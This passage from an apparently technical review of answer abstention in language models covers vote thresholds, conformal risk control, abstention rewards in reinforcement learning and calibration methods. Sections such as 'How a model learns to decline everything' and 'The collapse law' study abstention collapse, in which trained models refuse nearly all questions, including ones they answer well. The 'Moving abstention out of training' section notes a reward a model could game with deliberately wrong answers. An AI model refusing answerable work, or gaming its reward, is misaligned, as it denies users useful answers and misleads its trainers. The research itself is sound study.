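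More seriously, the share of answerable image questions answered correctly fell by nearly 12 percentage points compared with answering everything. Almost all the answerable questions the system declined therefore seem to be ones Claude gets right when it has to answer. The system also answered 83% of the unanswerable image questions, so at least six samples usually agreed. Madhusudhan and colleagues attribute the poor result on images to samples that gave different wrong answers, but in that case no answer would have had six votes and the system would have declined.

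The same rule works much better in mathematics. Gu and colleagues sampled 16 chains per problem from Qwen3-8B on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult competition problems, and weighted each vote by a separate model's rating of the chain. The system answered only when one answer received more than half of the weighted vote. It answered 56% of the problems and got 83% of those right, compared with 53% accuracy on all problems.

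### Three runs that agree

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models as agents that could search for documents, retrieve their text and submit an answer. Each model ran ten times on each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Mehta drew from these ten runs to compare a single run, a majority vote of three, and a rule of answering only when all three agree. The two columns on the right apply the break-even scoring with λ = 3 to Mehta's results.

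| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage when all three agree | Points per 100 questions, one run | Points per 100 questions, all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% | −6 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% | 26 | 32 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% | 18 | 29 |
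| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% | −11 | −4 |

Voting alone added 0 to 2 percentage points to accuracy. Answering only when the runs agreed gave 87–88% accuracy for Llama, Claude and GPT-5, at 54–62% coverage. For Gemini, even the unanimous answers were right less than 75% of the time, so with a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, declining every question would score best.

Mehta's results with five runs show why the break-even rule has to apply to each level of agreement separately. GPT-5's answers with at least three votes out of five were 84% correct, above the 75% needed to break even at λ = 3. But the figures imply that answers with exactly four votes were right about 76% of the time and those with exactly three about 71%, so the system should accept answers with four votes and decline at three. Each of these groups contains fewer than 30 questions, so the exact cut-off is uncertain.

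Mehta attributes the small gain from voting to early mistakes, such as searching for the wrong person, that send the rest of a run in the wrong direction. Voting fails in this way only if several independent runs make the same early mistake. Some apparent errors were just differences in wording. On the hardest questions, when an agent reached an answer by the same one or two routes every time, about 30% of the answers marked wrong were correct, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer key had "Pasek & Paul".

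Agreement also predicted errors better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.65–0.74 against 0.48–0.55 for the three models compared. Combining the two signals did not help. For reasoning models without tools, Del and colleagues found that stated confidence was the better predictor and that combining the signals did help. One possible reason for the difference is that Mehta asked for the confidence number in a separate request after each run, whereas Del and colleagues had each chain end with one.

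Mehta presents agreement as a signal that needs no labelled questions, and he found that it performed about as well as a threshold set on labelled data. Similar results are expected because both methods rank the questions by the same agreement. But known answers were needed to find that unanimous answers were 88% accurate for GPT-5 and 73% accurate for Gemini.

### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods use labelled questions to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Gu and colleagues apply one of them, conformal risk control, to pooled chains.

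They begin by replacing the plain vote share with a weighted one. Each chain gets a weight from a quality score, such as a reward model's rating, and the confidence value ν is

ν = (total weight of the chains that give the winning answer) / (total weight of all chains)

If five chains answer 45 with a weight of 1 each and three answer 40 with a weight of 2 each, 40 wins with ν = 6/11, or 0.55. With equal weights, ν is the ordinary vote share and 45 wins.

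To set the threshold τ, the developer takes n questions with known answers, samples the chains, and records ν and whether the winning answer is right. The developer also chooses a target α for the share of all questions that the system may answer wrongly. The procedure then picks the lowest τ for which

(wrong answers with ν above τ) / n ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

With n = 200 and α = 0.10, the right side is 0.0955, which allows 19 wrong answers. The developer can sort the wrong answers by ν and set τ at the twentieth highest value, so at most 19 lie above it. For a new question, the system answers if ν is greater than τ and declines otherwise.

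The small correction, (1 − α)/n, accounts for the new question, which brings the 200 calibration questions to 201. If all 201 come from the same source, the new question is equally likely to be any of them. Even if its answer is wrong and above the threshold, at most 20 of the 201 answers are, so the chance of such an error on the new question is at most 20/201, just under 10%. The rule needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled questions, which is 9 for a 10% target and 49 for a 2% target. With fewer, it declines every question.

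This procedure bounds the expected hallucination ratio, which is the probability that the system answers and is wrong. It does not bound the error rate among the answers given, and a system could meet the bound by always declining. The bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, not for each one. On MATH-Hard with a 5% target, Qwen3-8B's average error was 4.6%, but its error exceeded 5% in 9 of 20 random splits of the data.

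The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. Random draws from one large pool of questions satisfy this. The chains and their quality scores must also not depend on the correct answer. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate or the weights are poor, but poor scores lead to more declined questions.

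The error penalty can determine which α to use. The table shows average results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-Hard, with the score at λ = 3 added.

| Target α | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Hallucination ratio | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (answer everything) | 100% | 53.4% | 46.6% | −86 |
| 10% | 55% | 83.2% | 9.4% | 18 |
| 5% | 45% | 90.2% | 4.6% | 27 |
| 2% | 4% | 91.4% | 0.3% | 3 |

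The 5% target scores best here. At 2%, the rule declined every question in some splits, and losing correct answers lowered the score more than avoiding errors raised it.

Weighting the votes mainly increased coverage, the share of questions the model answered. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered 84% of questions with weighted votes and 70% with plain ones when both were set to answer 5% of all questions wrongly. Weighting improves the choice of answer much less. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and found none significantly more accurate than plain voting after correcting for the number of tests.

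No threshold helps if right and wrong answers have similar vote shares. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that agreement among a few samples could not identify the hard science problems on which further voting would make small models less accurate. Even the strictest threshold also accepts unanimous errors, which limits how far it can reduce the error rate. On 35 of 1,300 MATH problems, Qwen3-14B gave the same answer in all 16 chains and the grader marked it wrong. A calibration set of 200 would contain about five of these, but a 2% error target allows only three errors, so the rule declined every question in 18 of 20 splits. At least 24 of the 35 answers were correct, but the grader had rejected them for reasons such as being written as −1/4 instead of −0.25.

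### When the questions change

Exchangeability fails when users ask a different kind of question from those in the calibration set. Gu and colleagues tested this by setting the threshold on GSM8K's grade-school problems and applying it to the harder competition problems in MATH. The target was to answer at most 5% of problems wrongly, but Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, answered 34.1% of all the MATH problems wrongly. It still answered 89.5% of the set because its vote shares stayed high on wrong answers.

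The reverse change, from MATH to GSM8K, discards correct answers. With a threshold set on MATH, Gemma declined every GSM8K problem, although it gets about 91% of them right. The small DeepSeek-R1 model answered 36% of GSM8K problems, compared with 80% under a threshold set on GSM8K.

Qwen3-1.7B stayed fairly close to its target in both directions, which the researchers link to its similar accuracy on the two datasets. But the accuracies were similar partly because a leftover formatting tag made the parser reject many of the model's correct answers. Removing the tag raised its majority-vote accuracy from 73% to 91% on GSM8K but only from 71% to 77% on MATH. Without this fault, the model might have failed like the others.

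Recalibrating on a few questions of the new kind largely corrected the excess errors. With a 10% error target, a threshold set on GSM8K let Gemma answer 40.9% of MATH problems wrongly. Setting the threshold on 25 labelled MATH problems cut this to 6.1%, but coverage fell to 19%. The low coverage reflects how poorly Gemma's agreement separates right answers from wrong ones on MATH. A developer still has to notice that the questions have changed, and high vote shares don't indicate this.

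### Questions that are flawed

A vote measures how uncertain the model is, but a flawed question may not make the model uncertain. For example, when a question about a dog's medicine leaves out the dog's weight, every chain may assume the same weight.

Voting catches some flawed questions. The strict-majority rule declined 69% of the unanswerable document questions, but at most about half of the answerable ones. Whether voting catches a flaw probably depends on how visible the flaw is. Madhusudhan and colleagues ran Claude once per question with a prompt that asked for reasoning and warned of the consequences of errors. Claude declined 86.4% of the document questions with missing evidence, but only 37.6% of those where a false caption contradicted an intact document. When the evidence conflicted, the model tended to reconcile it and answer anyway. If most chains reconcile it in the same way,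 a vote will accept that answer.

Calibration can account for flawed questions without detecting them. Suppose unanimous answers to sound questions are right 88% of the time, and a fraction u of the questions with unanimous answers have no correct answer. A unanimous answer is then right with probability 0.88 × (1 − u). This falls below 0.75 once u exceeds about 15%, and with a penalty of 3 the system should then decline even when the vote is unanimous. The conformal guarantee also covers flawed questions if the calibration set contains them in a realistic proportion and counts every answer to them as wrong. Including them lowers coverage, because the threshold treats flawed and sound questions with the same vote share alike.

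To keep the coverage, the system needs a separate test of the question, such as the evidence check that did well on images. Such a test can also reject answerable questions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact*, the models gave the question as the reason for at least 94.6% of their abstentions on questions they could often answer correctly. Madhusudhan and colleagues had a second copy of Claude review each answer and overrule it if the evidence seemed insufficient. On image questions, this raised the share of unanswerable questions declined from 1.2% to 82.9% but lowered the share of answerable questions answered correctly from 60.7% to 38.2%.

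## Abstention rewards in reinforcement learning

Training can change how often a model's chains end in "I don't know", whereas a threshold on the vote share leaves the model unchanged. The usual RLVR reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. This favours guessing, since even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 on average.

A ternary reward applies the break-even scoring during training. The model gets 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. With λ = 1, guessing a birthday loses 0.99 points on average. As with a vote, the best policy is to answer only if the chance p of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

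Some researchers use other reward scales. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention r and a wrong answer 0, the confidence threshold for answering is r. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, the threshold is (1 + r)/2.

### Why guessing survives training

Kalai and colleagues trace false answers to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text, and they prove that it will usually make errors even if the text contains none. They prove this by using the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a set probability. The model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's if false statements far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities roughly match its training text.

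Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern in the text that would help a classifier. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model is expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by always saying "I don't know", but it would then imitate the text poorly.

Later training could teach the model to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this because it doesn't penalize wrong answers. They compare a Model A that declines whenever it is unsure with a Model B that is otherwise the same but always guesses. Suppose both can reliably answer 60 of 100 questions, and B guesses 4 of the other 40 correctly. B then scores 64 to A's 60, but if each wrong answer lost a point, B's score would fall to 28 and A's would stay at 60. Kalai and colleagues think new hallucination tests will not fix this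 as long as developers compete mainly on the old benchmarks, so they want to change how the old benchmarks are scored.

In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) found that none of four widely used benchmarks, including GSM8K and the multiple-choice test MMLU, gives credit for declining. A random guess at a four-option MMLU question earns a quarter of a point on average. Ravikumar also cites a 2025 index that uses λ = 1, on which only three of 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

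### The hallucination tax

RLVR uses the usual scoring as a training reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect on abstention in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small models on problems from mathematics competitions, then tested them on unanswerable questions. Refusal rates fell by more than 80% in some cases and ended near zero in most, a loss they call the hallucination tax. Kirichenko and colleagues also saw abstention drop after the RLVR stage of Tülu 3.

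As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions, for example by deleting a necessary number or making a condition vague. One original problem asks how many words suit a speech of 30 to 45 minutes at 150 words a minute, which can't be answered if the permitted length is removed.

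| Model | Refusal, altered maths problems | Refusal, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |

Each arrow runs from the result of standard training to the result of training with the altered problems. The three larger models learned to refuse, but the smallest barely learned to on mathematics problems. Accuracy on a set of 40 harder competition problems fell by 3 to 10 percentage points.

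The high refusal rates on factual questions are hard to interpret because none of these questions, such as where all aliens are located, has an answer, and the five answerable benchmarks are all mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse every factual question would therefore score just as well. The training data was also somewhat noisy, since about 13% of the o3-mini alterations that the researchers checked had failed to make the problem properly unanswerable.

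This reward gives no credit for declining an answerable problem that is too hard for the model, but it can still teach some caution about hard problems. Suppose a tenth of the problems have been altered to be unanswerable and the model cannot tell which. Declining then scores 0.1 on average and answering scores 0.9p, where p is the model's chance of solving an answerable problem, so declining scores higher when p is below about 11%. A ternary reward lets the developer choose that threshold.

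### Reinforced Hesitation

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, first tested whether stating a penalty for wrong answers in the prompt is enough to make models abstain. They gave 11 leading models questions from GSM8K, GPQA and a medical exam, with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With a 100-point penalty, a model that is wrong 10% of the time and never abstains averages −9.1 points per question. Models don't seem to adjust their caution to a stated penalty, though they can respond strongly to other instructions, as when GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined most of Zhao and colleagues' questions.

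Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Each puzzle gives statements from five to seven inhabitants, and the model must work out who is a knight. About a third of the puzzles are classed as hard. They prompted the model to say "I don't know" if it wasn't confident enough, and λ was almost the only difference between runs.

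| λ | Wrong answers | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 15% | almost none |
| 1, 2 and 5 | under 2% | 5–10% of easy puzzles, 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | under 1% | about 40% overall, over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | none | all puzzles |

The abstentions were well chosen. The model trained without a penalty got 84% of its answers right, while those trained with λ = 1 or 2 got 95–99% of theirs right and declined 15–30% of the puzzles. The result for λ = 1 is slightly worse than the table suggests. This model answered 77.5% of the test puzzles correctly and declined 19.5%, leaving about 3% wrong or badly formatted.

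With a penalty of λ = 10, abstention rose to about 90% early in training and then settled near 40%, so the model had not forgotten how to solve the puzzles. With λ = 20, abstention never came back down. The model declined every puzzle and earned 0 points, but this was not the best policy, because the λ = 10 model would earn 0.56 points per puzzle under the same penalty.

A limit of 4,096 tokens per chain complicates the results. At the start of training, about 40% of chains ran past the limit, each incurring a total penalty of 1.5λ, more than the penalty for an ordinary wrong answer. Average chain length then fell from over 3,000 tokens to between 1,200 and 2,200. The model may therefore have abstained on some hard puzzles because it lacked space, and it might have solved them with a higher limit.

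### Asking again or taking a vote

Mohamadi and colleagues also tested a way to follow up on abstentions, called "self-cascading", which asks the same model again until it answers or uses up a budget of chains. They compared it with majority voting on the model trained with λ = 1. In the table, wrong answers are what remains after correct answers and abstentions, and the last two columns add the break-even scoring.

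| Method | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Points per 100, λ = 1 | Points per 100, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 77.5% | 19.5% | 3% | 74.5 | 68.5 |
| Vote over 64 chains | 79.5% | 19% | 1.5% | 78 | 75 |
| Ask again, up to 64 chains | 92.5% | 0.5% | 7% | 85.5 | 71.5 |

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that asking again outperforms voting, and on accuracy it clearly does. But asking again also gives several times as many wrong answers, so voting scores higher once λ exceeds about 2.4. The vote also seems to have counted "I don't know" as an ordinary answer, which let that response win on nearly every puzzle the model usually declined. Like asking again, a vote that ignored abstentions would have answered most of these puzzles, and it could have used all the available answers instead of only the first.

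Asking several models in sequence gave almost the same results as voting, with fewer samples. The system asked the λ = 10 model first and passed each abstention on to the models trained with λ = 5, 2, 1 and 0 in turn. It got 88.1% of puzzles right and 11.5% wrong, using an average of 2.2 reasoning chains per puzzle. Voting over 64 chains from the λ = 0 model got 88% right and 12% wrong. However, the sequential system requires the developer to train five models.

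All these results come from one model with 1.7 billion parameters and one type of puzzle. Whether asking again helps depends heavily on the type of question. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a fresh chain may find the solution. If the model has never learned someone's birthday, a fresh chain only gives it another chance to guess. A model that declines in 95% of its chains and guesses in the other 5% has a 96% chance of guessing at least once in 64 attempts.

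### How a model learns to decline everything

The λ = 20 run is an example of abstention collapse, in which a model learns during training to decline nearly every question. This collapse can happen even with a small penalty under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in each rollout group.

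When a rollout group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them does not affect the normalized advantages. Suppose a group contains six wrong answers, which earn −1, and two abstentions, which earn 0. The mean reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each wrong answer gets an advantage of about −0.58 and each abstention about +1.73. If an abstention earns −0.5 instead, the mean is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, but the advantages are the same. They also stay the same if a wrong answer earns −10.

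The size of the penalty λ for a wrong answer matters again when the group also contains a correct answer. With five wrong answers, two abstentions and one correct answer, the advantages at λ = 1 are −0.71, +0.71 and +2.12. At λ = 10 they are −0.77, +1.22 and +1.42, so an abstention is reinforced almost as strongly as the correct answer. If all eight chains abstain, the group has no effect.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined rollout groups from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions. Among the groups that could affect abstention, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. With rewards of 1, 0 and −1, abstention rose rapidly early in training while accuracy fell, and models often ended up declining every question. They call this the "abstention trap".

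The effect was extreme in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. When an abstention also earned 0, the model got 49% of the questions right. When an abstention earned 0.05, the model declined 99.9% of the questions. The best policy would have been to answer almost everything, since answering has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 5%.

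Fine-tuning on examples of successful searches before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse. Even a reward of 0.8 for abstaining then produced only 44% abstention. One likely reason is that more groups contained a correct answer from the start, so abstentions were more often compared with answers that earned a higher reward.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions, where a wrong answer earned −1. They saw both collapse and its opposite.

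| Reward for abstaining | Break-even threshold | Granite-3.3-2B declined | Qwen3-4B declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

At an abstention reward of 0, Granite answered about 21% of the questions and got 71% of those right. At a reward of 0.3, answering scores better than abstaining when accuracy is above 65%, so these answers would still have been worth giving, but the model gave none. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the figures are rough.

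The same model did not learn to abstain on open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, it said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses, so groups of eight chains almost never contained an abstention to reinforce. To fix this, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". The final model declined 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Without the fine-tuning, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, which is better unless λ exceeds about 3.9.

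### The collapse law

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) gives a mathematical account of the collapse that doesn't depend on dividing by the standard deviation. Developers often add a penalty, called a KL anchor, for moving away from the model's original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. One would expect this penalty to keep a model answering if it originally answered nearly everything.

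Suppose the model answers a question with probability σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), where training adjusts the number v. For one question considered alone, the combined push on v is

σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

Here m = (1 + λ)q − λ is the average reward for answering when the answer is right with probability q, v₀ is the value of v before training, and β is the strength of the anchor. The slope σ′(v) equals σ(v)(1 − σ(v)), and it multiplies both the reward term and the anchor term. If the model answers 88% of the time, the slope is about 0.11. If it answers 0.1% of the time, the slope is about 0.001, so both terms are about a hundred times weaker and the anchor is much less able to make the model answer more often again.

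This alone would not make a model decline questions it answers well. If every question had its own v, training with a weak anchor would end close to the break-even rule. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all questions, so training it to decline hard ones also affects easy ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and λ is 4.5. Answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. Because the loss is larger than the gain, training can push the model towards declining both.

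Che and colleagues prove that collapse follows when abstention is an action the model chooses during training, answering everything loses points on average, and the questions share an internal signal of limited range. The average reward then rises towards zero roughly as 1/t, where t is training time. A developer who watches only the reward will see steady improvement while the model stops answering.

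GRPO causes another problem once the model rarely answers. In a group of 16 chains with 15 abstentions and one answer, that answer gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, regardless of λ. The effective threshold for answering is therefore 50%, when with λ = 4.5 it should be 82%. As a result, training encourages answers that are right between 50% and 82% of the time, even though they lose points on average. Discarding groups with identical rewards and sampling new ones does not help, because it uses correspondingly more chains for each training step.

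Reinforced Hesitation used a variant called Dr.GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the size of λ kept its effect, which may be why the moderate penalties worked. According to Che and colleagues, this change does not remove the basic danger of collapse.

The researchers tested the theory on a real model by training Qwen2.5-1.5B three times on factual questions, without dividing by the standard deviation. They chose a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything loses points. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% right. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard training questions, and the median stayed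 at 1.000. This is good evidence that the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

In a single run, the 7B version also collapsed within ten steps, answered almost no questions for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered. Collapse can therefore be temporary, but few developers would keep training that long.

The theory doesn't predict when a particular system will collapse. TruthRL, an earlier method that uses the ternary reward with λ = 1, reportedly reduces hallucination without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues suggest that answering its training questions may not lose points on average. But Gao and colleagues also trained Llama with TruthRL's reward on questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, and the model initially got most of those questions wrong. After training, it declined 54% of the test questions, a large share but far from all.

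### Moving abstention out of training

Che and colleagues' repair requires the model to answer every question during training and to report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a weight greater than 1. The system abstains only after training, when c is below λ/(1 + λ).

The squared term is the Brier score, which is best on average when c equals q, the true chance of being right. The α term keeps the model from increasing its reward by giving wrong answers. Without it, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports c = 0.3 earns 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 on average, but it would earn 1 by giving only wrong answers with c = 0. With α = 2, the first strategy earns 1.39 on average and the second still earns 1.

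This reward worked on the same mixture of questions. For the 1.5B model, coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7B model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy in a single run.

A small linear layer computed the model's confidence from its internal state after it read the question, so it is unclear whether confidence written as text would work as well. All the live tests also used Qwen2.5 models and required the model to choose between answering and declining in its first token. Ordinary refusals in free text might behave differently.

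Che and colleagues note that any method that requires answers during training and applies a threshold only afterwards avoids this collapse. Declining by vote share works this way.

### Rewards that depend on the model's success

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether or not the model could have answered the question. KARL, REIN and AWA-RL give a larger reward for abstaining on questions the model tends to get wrong.

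In KARL and REIN, the reward for abstaining depends on whether any chain in the rollout group is right. A program checks this by comparing each chain's answer with the reference answer. The table shows KARL's full reward and the abstention part of REIN's (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome for one chain | KARL, some chain right | KARL, no chain right | REIN, some chain right | REIN, no chain right |
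|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +1 | – | +1 | – |
| Wrong answer | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstention | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Abstention counts as a mistake if even one answer in the group is correct, including by luck. A model that is right 5% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 56% of groups of 16. On a yes-or-no question, random guessing will produce one in almost every group.

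The resulting threshold is low. Suppose the other 15 chains in a group of 16 all answer. They are all wrong with probability (1 − p)¹⁵, so under KARL's reward an abstention earns 2(1 − p)¹⁵ − 1 on average, while an answer earns 2p − 1. Abstaining therefore earns more on average only if (1 − p)¹⁵ is greater than p, which requires p to be below about 13%.

KARL's reward alone does not remove the abstention trap, because training on a group with only wrong answers and abstentions still reinforces the abstentions. Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, part of the data uses the ordinary reward of 1 or 0, under which such groups have no effect. Once the model answers more questions correctly, they switch all the data to the reward in the table.

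On NaturalQuestions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 38.7% of questions correctly and 55.3% incorrectly before training. Training with a reward of 1 or 0 gave 56.3% correct and 43.7% incorrect, with no abstentions. KARL gave 42.7% correct and 16.7% incorrect. The next table compares KARL with the fixed ternary reward (λ = 1) and gives the penalty below which KARL scores higher.

| Benchmark | Ternary reward: correct, wrong | KARL: correct, wrong | KARL scores higher if λ is below |
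|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 34.9%, 11.5% | 42.7%, 16.7% | 1.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.4%, 6.3% | 67.9%, 8.6% | 2.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 39.0%, 4.0% | 57.7%, 9.5% | 3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 71.9%, 10.0% | 80.0%, 10.9% | 9.0 |

KARL gives more correct answers on every benchmark, but also more wrong ones, as its low threshold would suggest. It is the better choice if the penalty for mistakes is fairly small. With a penalty of 3, the fixed reward scores higher on NaturalQuestions and slightly higher on TriviaQA.

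REIN also makes the model judge its draft answer before finalising it, and rewards the judgement if it matches the reference answer. Huang and colleagues report that REIN cuts their "hallucination proxy", the share of wrong answers that the model judged reliable, by 58–72%. The hallucination ratio fell less, by about 39–58% compared with the base models.

An ablation with Qwen2.5-7B helps isolate the effect of the abstention reward. It compares a version that learned only to judge its drafts and answered every question with the full version, which could also decline to answer.

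| Benchmark | Judging only: correct, wrong | Full REIN: correct, wrong | Declined by full REIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.2%, 14.8% | 85.0%, 8.8% | 6.2% |
| MATH | 51.2%, 48.8% | 50.9%, 32.6% | 16.5% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 70.3%, 29.7% | 69.2%, 21.6% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.1%, 17.9% | 80.9%, 12.6% | 6.5% |

Adding abstention reduced errors by 5 to 16 percentage points and accuracy by at most about one point. On MATH, the model still answered nearly a third of all problems incorrectly.

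AWA-RL, by Zhang and colleagues, measures success before training begins. A separate version of the model that never abstains answers each training question, which gives an estimated success rate p̂. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention starts from

1 − max(p̂, 0.05)^γ

The researchers call γ, which lies between 0 and 1, the "courage" factor. If p̂ is 0.2, an abstention earns 0.8 with γ = 1 but only about 0.28 with γ = 0.2. Lowering γ therefore encourages more attempts. If p̂ is accurate, lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 moves the threshold for answering from 50% to about 25%.

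A correction then adjusts this reward according to how often the whole training batch abstains. Suppose the estimates imply that 20% of chains should abstain, but 60% do. The correction lowers the reward in the example from 0.28 to about −0.36. An abstention now earns less than a wrong answer, so training discourages abstention even in a group with no correct answer. Reversing the order of these two rewards addresses the problem with normalised advantages, which depend only on that order.

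Zhang and colleagues tested AWA-RL on three benchmarks that require combining several facts found by search. With γ = 0.2, after fine-tuning on example searches, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.9% while selective accuracy rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. The gain over a well-chosen fixed reward was smaller. At a selective accuracy of about 70%, AWA-RL with γ = 0.5 answered 48.4% of all questions correctly, compared with 46.9% for a fixed abstention reward of 0.4.

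All three methods measure the model's success, which can differ from agreement. If 16 chains give the same wrong answer, that answer's vote share is 1, but KARL and REIN treat the question as one the model cannot answer and reward it for declining. If one chain is right and the other 15 give different wrong answers, the highest vote share is 1/16, but both methods penalise an abstention. In principle, training on success could teach a model to decline questions on which its chains agree on a wrong answer, which no vote threshold can do. However, this training requires a reference answer for every question, unlike training with rewards computed from agreement alone.

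## Training on agreement without reference answers

A developer can measure agreement between chains on any available questions because it requires no reference answers. The developer can then use agreement as a training signal for a separate confidence predictor, for the model's own choice to abstain, or for its answers. Unlike training a separate predictor, training the answers changes the model's chains and therefore the vote share that an abstention rule depends on.

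### Predicting agreement from a single chain

Zollo and colleagues' method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), estimates how often newly sampled chains would repeat an answer, using only the chain that produced it. Preparing the method requires unlabelled questions of the kind the system will face.

1. For each question, sample two chains.
2. Record 1 if their final answers match and 0 if they differ.
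3. Give the first chain a score. This can be the average probability of its tokens, or the output of a small logistic model that learns, on part of the questions, to predict a match from the reasoning model's internal state at the end of the chain.
4. On the remaining questions, fit a curve from scores to matches that never falls as the score rises. This is called isotonic regression.
5. At deployment, sample one chain, compute its score and read the confidence off the curve.

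The fitting in step 4 pools neighbouring groups when the match rate drops from one to the next. If four equally sized groups of questions, in order of score, have match rates of 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, the middle two both get their average, 0.55.

One comparison per question is enough because it is right on average. Let S be the agreement rate of the first chain's answer and B the recorded match. B equals 1 with probability S, so its mean is S, and averaging over all answers with the same score U gives

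E[B | U] = E[S | U]

Suppose half the questions with a given score have an agreement rate of 0.9 and half have a rate of 0.5, for an average of 0.7. Comparing two chains on each of 100 questions uses 200 chains and estimates that average with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 0.046. Sampling 20 chains on each of ten questions would measure those ten rates much more accurately, but the standard error of the average would be 0.070, since ten questions can easily include too many of one kind. BASC still gives all these questions a confidence of 0.7 because their scores are the same, so how well it separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the score.

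Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, and six of them on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. Each of the 36 combinations of model and question set had 400 questions for preparation and 600 for testing. The table gives averages over all 36.

| Source of confidence | Chains per answer at deployment | ECE | AUROC |
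|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 1, plus a separate response | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| BASC on token probability | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| BASC, learned score, 2 chains per training question | 1 | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| BASC, learned score, 5 chains per training question | 1 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Same two stages, trained on reference answers | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |
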